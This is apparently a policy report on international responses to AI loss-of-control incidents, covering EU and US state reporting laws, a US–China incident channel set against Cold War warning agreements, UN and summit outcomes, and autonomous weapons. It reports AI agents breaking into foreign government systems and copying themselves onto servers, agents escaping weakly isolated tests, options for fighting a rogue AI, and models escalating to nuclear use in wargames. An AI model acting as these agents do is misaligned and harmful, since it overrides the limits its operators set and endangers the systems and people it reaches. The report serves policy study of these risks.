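The Code covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act works the same way, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Releasing a model's weights for free also counts as placing it on the market, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rules that way. The Commission's strongest threat is to fine the company or shut it out of the market. This works well against a company with European customers but badly against one with no staff or revenue in Europe, particularly once users have downloaded its model.

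The American states rely on many leading developers being based or doing business there. New York limits its act to frontier models developed or operated in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive legal challenges. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning location, though a court would presumably expect some connection with California. Companies usually write a single safety framework for all their models, so Californian rules can influence a test carried out in London, but those rules don't give Britain a right to see the results.

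### Objections

Industry groups opposed the state laws before they passed. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and its reporting mandates vague. The complaint about vagueness has proved more accurate than the one about burden. Only companies with revenue above $500 million face California's penalties, and many of them already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But neither California's law nor the AI Act makes clear whether companies must report a harmless break-in, the kind of incident they had in 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* had already noted that the Code leaves the criteria for serious incidents open.

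The dispute over pre-emption is about whether federal law should replace the states' laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour rule as part of another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Reporting would be simpler for companies with one deadline and one recipient, and a federal agency is better placed than a state office to contact a foreign government. Both state laws already allow the state to let companies comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least as strict. But Congress could override the state laws with something weaker. The Senate draft would not obviously do so, since it would give the federal government a power to block models that no state has.

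The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable as long as someone checks what companies disclose, but enforcement has been thin so far. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They complained that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or hires many more people, the office could receive more reports than it can read.

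## What could a warning channel between governments do?

None of these laws requires one government to warn another about a stray AI agent, but governments can agree to warn each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They have published almost nothing about how it will work, so the best guide to what it could achieve is the record of older warning agreements, most of them from the Cold War.

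### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The channel grew out of trade talks. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China were discussing AI guardrails, though he doubted they would be if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On 20 September he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials there proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began three days later.

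Both governments had published the results by 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The item sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November and provides for a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet uses almost the same words but calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese readout of the leaders' talks also says that "AI must be kept under human control", which doesn't commit either government to any particular step. Lonergan compares this line to a 2024 statement by the two countries on nuclear weapons.

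The US and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI safety channel, and it is unclear which one the two countries would use if an AI agent were found on a military network.

In a speech in November, Bessent said that the dialogue would let the two countries exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not promise to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He said the governments were still establishing the incident channel.

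It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. The trade side of the September deal moved faster. Its new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

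The leaders' own conversation might count as the exchange. Its main known result on AI came from Bessent, who said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

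### Four older agreements

Lonergan argues that the arrangement is better judged as a confidence-building measure, and that it is not arms control because it has no enforcement or verification. She describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, but some older warning agreements were binding treaties. Four of them had quite different triggers.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | How it travels |
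|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow (1963) | Any emergency in which a leader wants to use it | Leader to leader, originally by teleprinter |
| US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects or interference on missile-warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war; also some planned missile launches | Government to government, by hotline if urgent |
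| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Ships or aircraft manoeuvring close to each other, or a planned exercise that could endanger others | Signals between ships, public warnings to sailors and pilots, and reports through naval attachés |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country | To the affected countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency |

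The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. Its first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, US aircraft took off from carriers in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack, not to join the war. An AI channel would have much the same purpose, letting one government explain an alarming event before the other has to guess.

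Less is publicly known about the 1971 agreement. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into an American warning system, which showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The American press soon reported the false alarm, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States doesn't seem to have warned him first. The event fitted the agreement's triggers badly, since there was no unidentified object and nobody had interfered with the system. An AI agreement with an equally specific list of triggers might not cover the most important incidents.

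The Incidents at Sea agreement was the most routinely used. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other at close range, and several ships had collided. Under the agreement, crews had to keep clear of each other and stop simulating attacks, for instance by aiming guns at passing ships. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints, even when relations were bad in the early 1980s, and serious incidents became less common. The agreement did not stop deliberate acts such as the one in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

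The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster in April that year. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Under the convention, the country where an accident happens must report its time, place and nature, then supply the likely cause, the expected course and regular updates. Each country must also name a contact point that the International Atomic Energy Agency can reach at any hour. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent information to the agency, which passed it on to other countries.

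### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an American company uses an AI agent to collect shipping prices. The agent breaks into the computers of a port operator in Qingdao, a Chinese city with a large naval base, and leaves copies of itself running on several servers there.

Somebody has to detect the intrusion before either government can warn the other. In the 2026 cases, detection took between about two days and seven months. If the company finds the intrusion, it can tell Washington, but no federal law specifically requires it to. The port may well notice before the company does. Since Chinese network operators have to report serious incidents within hours, Beijing could be studying an intrusion from American servers while Washington knows nothing about it. The most useful message would then be a question from Beijing. The 1971 agreement allowed either side to ask for information about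 an unexplained nuclear incident, but neither government's published text on the AI channel mentions such requests.

Once Washington knows, officials must decide whether the incident meets the threshold for a warning. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving a country's own models, but as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it's not clear which incidents would count. It is also unclear which country an open-weight model belongs to. If a criminal in Brazil ran a Chinese model against an American hospital, Beijing might have no way of knowing it had something to report. A very broad threshold would overwhelm the staff with ordinary hacking cases. One workable test might be whether an autonomous AI action has reached a government, military or critical infrastructure system in the other country, even if it has done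 no damage. The Qingdao intrusion would meet that test on the first day.

Beijing must then be sure that the message is from the US government and is not a drill, and get it to somebody who can act. The hotline's operators encrypted their messages and tested the line every hour. Real warnings have still gone wrong. In 2008, Slovenia told Austria about a leak at its Krško nuclear plant on a form meant for exercises. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin's aides then activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread for almost 36 hours. Bessent and He, who discussed the AI channel in New York, deal mainly with economic policy, while the people who would have to act in Qingdao work in cyber defence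 and the navy. Neither government has said who will staff the channel.

The port then needs technical facts, such as what the company told the agent to do, which systems it entered, how to recognise its activity and whether it can copy itself. The US government would have to get most of these from the company, which might still be working them out. Some could show Beijing how capable the model is, or reveal a weakness in software that American organisations use too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and put off negotiating detailed disclosure rules (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). This would be a reasonable way to start discussing past incidents, but during a live one the port needs details that a cautious government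 would hold back.

Beijing may also want help. The company can stop what is running on its own machines, but the copies are on Chinese servers, and American engineers who disabled them without permission would be committing a second intrusion. A second convention from 1986, on assistance after nuclear accidents, deals with a similar problem. The affected state asks for help and specifies what it needs, and it normally keeps overall direction of the work on its territory. Brazil received help under this system in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy source. Nothing that Washington or Beijing has published about the AI channel covers requests for help.

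Finally, somebody has to decide when the incident is over. If the commanders in Qingdao had put the naval base on alert, they would want to know that the last copy was gone, but Washington could not tell them because it can't see the servers. Each side could confirm that the incident is over on its own systems and keep the line open for a few weeks in case a copy reappears. Governments have no agreed procedure for anything that follows the first message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without a shared understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

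### Planning a joint response

Several proposals would add an emergency plan to the warning. RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs that should raise an alarm. It also recommends that they decide who tells whom and prepare containment measures before an incident occurs. Most of this work is domestic, but a country can use a foreign warning much more easily if it already has such a plan.

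The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group that includes leading Chinese and Western scientists, made a more international proposal in Venice in September 2024. Each state would create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents at home, and these authorities would write a global contingency plan together. The people who answer an alert would then already know each other. Annual meetings did much the same for the two navies after 1972. But the proposal requires every important country to have such an authority, and South Korea's and America's AI institutes already differ on whether loss of control is a priority.

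The last resorts are a good reason to plan early. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of RAND, examined three ways of fighting a system that had spread around the world: special-purpose AI systems that hunt it down, a shutdown of large parts of the internet, and high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics. All three might fail, and the last two would cause enormous damage in countries not involved in the incident. A government that began any of them without telling other nuclear powers could easily start the war that a warning channel is meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher's step-by-step escalation, which would come much earlier, also depends on other countries understanding the purpose of each step.

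Technical exchanges could begin before governments agree on an emergency plan. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that American and Chinese experts compare how they test for loss of control and how they build test environments that contain a model (China Daily). This seems one of the easier subjects to start with, because neither government benefits if the other's agents escape, and most of the known incidents began in badly isolated tests. Sharing containment methods carries some risk, since they also reveal what the model can do.

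### Would anyone send a warning, and would anyone believe it?

A government might keep quiet because, by sending a warning, it would admit that a company at home has lost track of its agent, and it may face a claim for compensation. A treaty duty to warn does not always overcome this reluctance. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that it was the source, and no country sent a notification under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium themselves, but they may not be able to detect an agent that reads files and leaves.

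The other side might also refuse to answer, or lie. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. When Carter used the hotline in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly a few days later that this was false. A government could likewise use an AI channel to claim that a deliberate cyberattack was an accident.

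Warnings are also useful to spies. A warning shows what the sender can detect, and the reply may show how quickly the other side found the intruder and which systems it worries about most. A government could send a false alarm just to watch the response. Officials who fear this will share as little as possible, which makes their warnings harder to act on.

A warning channel would not make any AI system safer, even if it worked perfectly. Lonergan points out that the arrangement would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. Unlike the AI arrangement, the Incidents at Sea agreement included rules of conduct as well as ways to communicate, so it did restrain crews. The AI arrangement may also let leaders look active while they resist stronger measures. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of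 AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Supporters of the channel can fairly answer that stronger measures were not on offer. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need (China Daily).

The narrower case for the channel is that it could stop an accident from looking like an attack, and for that purpose timing matters more than trust. If Washington explains the Qingdao intrusion only after Beijing has discovered it, Washington gives up nothing and the explanation proves little. If Washington gives notice first, with enough detail for the port to find every copy, it gives up access that a spy agency would have wanted to keep. Beijing would then have a good reason to believe the warning even if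 it distrusted the sender. A government might sacrifice one intrusion to hide another, but it would lose useful access each time.

This benefit disappears if the developer finds out late or tells no one. A channel between governments therefore depends on domestic reporting laws, which may not cover a harmless break-in. It also helps only the countries it connects. Australia's government, the only foreign one known to have suffered an intrusion in 2026, is not part of the arrangement.

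## What have the United Nations and the AI summits produced?

Australia, the United States, China and almost every other country belong to the United Nations, where AI has quickly become a main subject. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, and its Security Council has met to discuss loss of control, but none of this has placed a legal duty on any developer. Separate AI summits have produced voluntary commitments, which companies have only partly kept.

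### Resolution 79/325

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ideas for both came from an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

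The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They summarise existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter briefs in between. They may not prescribe policies or assess military uses of AI, and they cannot make developers hand over data.

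The Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs then summarise the discussion. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, and governments can ignore a summary they disagree with. These limits probably helped the resolution pass without a vote.

### The panel's findings and the first Dialogue

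One of the panel's central findings is that safeguards have not kept pace with AI's capabilities, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The panel considers agents an important change for governments, because rules written for chatbots or ordinary software are hard to apply to systems that act in the world. Testing is not keeping up either. Fudan University's summary gives two reasons: models may have memorised public test questions, and companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. There is also still no agreed way to measure human oversight.

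The panel had only a few months to write its first report. Much of the evidence was already in the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel adds political standing, because its members come from 37 countries and the General Assembly appointed them. By September it had published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, so it can respond to an incident within about two months.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU, the UN agency that coordinated the preparations, reports in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that speakers covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety and human rights. Costa Rica's technology minister, who co-chaired the safety discussion, argued for connecting different national approaches through shared standards instead of making them uniform. Other speakers said developing countries need help to evaluate AI systems and report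 incidents. Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab in India called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides.

The Geneva meeting produced no agreed rules on loss of control. It was also held too early to discuss two relevant incidents. An OpenAI model had entered Australia's Medicare portal less than three weeks before the meeting, but OpenAI had not yet found out. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the meeting closed. The Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, will be its first chance to discuss either incident.

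### The Security Council hears four briefings

The Security Council has discussed AI since a British-led meeting in July 2023, but the meeting that France called on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The speakers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

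All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the executives' requests. Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. This would help investigators most, though traces can contain private data and details useful to an attacker.

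They differed more on what should happen before an incident. Bengio went furthest:

- Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Frontier AI would need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance.

Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for ways to verify that states keep their promises. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Delangue warned against concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries. He wanted wider use of open-source tools, which had helped his company during the July attack.

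The two heads of frontier developers promised restraint. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had slowed development on its own before and would do so again, as Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports. Bengio told the Council not to count on such restraint.

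In July, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work of the panel he co-chairs. But in his September speech to the Council, he recommended licences and compulsory insurance, which gives governments that dislike those ideas an easier excuse to dismiss the panel's findings.

### How governments answered

The United States rejected new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger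 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records nearly the same American position at the UN in September 2025, so the incidents of 2026 don't seem to have changed it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the other side. He warned against "digital hegemony", called AI a shared asset for all humanity and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while the United States is blocking any global rules.

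France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the early atomic age and called for common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Liberia's ambassador argued that the Security Council should act before a collapse, because any technology that affects war and sovereignty falls within its remit.

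Guterres returned to the subject in the Council on 24 November. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Only governments can adopt such a framework.

### What the Council could order

The Security Council has much stronger powers than it has used on AI. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can determine that something threatens international peace. It can then use Chapter VII to impose duties on every member state, order sanctions and authorise force.

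Resolution 1540 is the most useful precedent. In February 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The main weapons treaties were written for governments, but Khan's network had worked through private suppliers in several countries. That April, the Security Council unanimously adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Every state must now prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and enforce that ban. States must also secure dangerous materials, control their borders and exports, and report on what they have done. A committee reviews the reports and matches states that need help with others that can provide it.

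An AI resolution could follow the same plan. The Council would order every state to pass laws requiring its developers to secure their models, contain agents during dangerous tests and report when an agent enters a foreign system, rather than regulate OpenAI directly. Each state would also have to name a contact point and pass on warnings. If such a resolution had already required warnings within 72 hours of a developer documenting an intrusion, Australia would have heard about the Medicare incident by 15 August instead of 10 September, because OpenAI had documented the case by 12 August.

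A Chapter VII resolution binds even countries that would never have joined a treaty, so a developer could not escape it by moving to another country. It can also take effect immediately, although governments still need time to pass the laws it requires.

The veto is the main obstacle to a binding Security Council resolution. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can block it. The United States would almost certainly veto one that it regarded as global governance. France could call the September meeting because the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions.

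Resolution 1540 was also much easier for the permanent members to accept. They could all keep their nuclear weapons, because the resolution was aimed at private traffickers and terrorists. With AI, the most important non-state actors are large companies in the United States and China. A resolution restricting only terrorists' use of AI would have a better chance of passing, but it would address misuse rather than AI systems acting on their own. It might also add little, because resolution 1540 already requires states to stop terrorists from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. To go much further, Amodei's proposed ban would need to put specific duties on developers.

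Some governments would object even without a veto. In 2004, Pakistan and India were uneasy about fifteen states making permanent law for everyone. Pakistan raised a similar worry about AI in September 2026. It supported pacing frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Enforcement of Resolution 1540 has also been uneven. Nearly all states have sent the 1540 committee at least one report, but many still have gaps in their laws, and the committee can't punish them.

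The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat under Article 39. The gap matters, but the Council can recognise a threat without identifying a culprit. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace, and it could treat a spreading AI system the same way. *Aware but Unwired* reports no consensus among the permanent members for a new AI body, and recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing experts. Those steps wouldn't stop an agent, but ambassadors would at least know whom to ask during an emergency.

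### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI summits began outside the UN, with far fewer participants. Their texts addressed loss of control most specifically in the first two years.

| Summit | Main text | What it contained on loss of control | Did the US and China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | A warning about "unintended issues of control" and possible catastrophic harm | Both |
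| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | A warning about models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission | Only the US |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries | No direct mention | Only China |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by nearly 90 countries and organisations | No direct mention | Both |

At Seoul, ministers planned to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained none. It dealt mainly with access, sustainability and jobs, and US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, Britain partly because it thought the text avoided the harder questions about national security. In Delhi, the hosts focused on development and wider access to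 AI. Companies made new voluntary commitments there, but these concerned data on how people use AI and testing in more languages.

The summits' best results are probably the ones that continued after the meetings ended. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes around the same time.

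### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy" any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

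By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. xAI had published only a draft in time for the Paris summit, and then missed its own deadline for the final version. The count is also a poor measure of the frameworks' quality, since companies chose their own thresholds.

The promise to stop has also weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing would do little good if competitors continued. Amodei's promise to the Council seven months later therefore depends on the company's judgement at the time rather than a fixed rule.

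It's hard to show that any of the 2026 break-ins violated the commitments. The companies had agreed to work towards sharing information, but not to warn victims or governments by a deadline. Still, the commitments made it easier to legislate. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law now require many of the same companies to write and follow safety frameworks.

### The network of institutes

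Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which is useful because two institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model if they prompt it differently or give it different tools. In a joint exercise in July 2025, members tested how agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity tasks.

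The network cannot order a recall or make a company submit a model. China isn't a member, although it has set up its own counterpart. In December 2025, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with measurement and evaluation, which reflects the American government's priorities but describes the work fairly well. The network could also be a good place to share lessons from failed tests, including a serious one at Britain's institute.

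### Everyone, or only the capable?

Supporters of universal bodies argue that countries without frontier developers also bear the risk. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, told Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries leaves the others with many questions. An AI agent can break into a ministry in any country, and a small group of countries might not think to warn one outside the group. At the General Assembly, Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI.

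The case for small groups is that they can move faster and include the states whose decisions matter most. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. The summit texts became vaguer about loss of control as more countries signed, which seems to support this argument, but politics had also changed. The US administration that warned about loss of control in 2023 had left office by the time of the Paris summit, and a small group would not have kept the subject on the agenda if the US had opposed it.

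Limits on training would depend mainly on the United States and China, and signatures from 190 other countries could not replace theirs. But a system for sharing incident warnings needs wide membership, because nobody knows in advance where an agent will appear. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN isn't leading the global discussion on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The UN could already host a directory of national contact points without settling who may train which model.

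Britain's plan for the G20 lies somewhere in between. The group includes the United States, China and several large developing countries, and it is small enough for detailed bargaining. But it works by consensus, so moving the talks there would not overcome the American objection.

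## How far have states got with rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions?

The longest-running talks on AI between governments concern autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have held these talks in Geneva since 2014, and a consensus rule like the G20's has held back progress. In November 2026, states agreed to continue the talks until 2028 without committing to binding rules. The United States and China have agreed on one sentence about human control over nuclear weapons.

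### When every machine works as built

Autonomous weapons could start or worsen a war by reacting to one another, even if none of them malfunctions. A harmless example of this problem occurred in April 2011, when two Amazon sellers were using software to price *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Both programs followed their instructions, but each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the book reached $23.7 million before anybody intervened.

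Suppose two rival navies keep uncrewed patrol boats in the same strait. One navy has programmed its boats to approach any vessel within five kilometres, and the other has programmed its boats to call for reinforcements when approached. Within an hour, dozens of boats are facing each other, though no officer on either side wanted that. If the boats may also fire when a targeting radar locks on to them, the shooting could start before either admiral has read a report, and the damage could not be undone.

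The admirals would also struggle to interpret what they saw. If a crewed warship steers at another ship, somebody has probably chosen to threaten it, but if software is steering, the same manoeuvre could be a threat, a default setting or a reaction to the other side's boats. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes similar worries in the views that governments and others sent to the UN secretary-general for a 2025 report on military AI. These included less time for targeting decisions, miscalculation and unintended escalation.

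Removing the crew can also calm a crisis. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because the expected 150 deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the risk of escalation comes mainly from automating the response, and in this case a person made the decision and had time to change his mind.

### How AI models play a nuclear crisis

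Armed forces also use general-purpose AI models for advice and planning. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Wall Street Journal and Axios reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations in operations against Iran in early 2026. How such models behave in a crisis therefore matters even if a person gives the final order.

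In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action from a range that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

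These numbers don't show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a real nuclear strike. The games started from severe crises, nobody's life depended on them, and there were no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. The deadline effect may be the most useful finding for governments, because faster weapons leave less time to decide, and a model that seems cautious in an unhurried test might not be cautious when time is short.

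### Ten years of talks about definitions

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This has sometimes worked, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army depended on them. Many governments thought consensus produced too little on landmines and cluster munitions, so they negotiated treaties outside the UN in 1997 and 2008.

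The parties created a group of experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on some principles, including that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 the parties asked it to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

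Support grew for a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The second would limit how states use all the others. A drone that attacks anything moving in a town would probably belong in the first tier. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could belong in the second, perhaps with limits on where and how long it operates.

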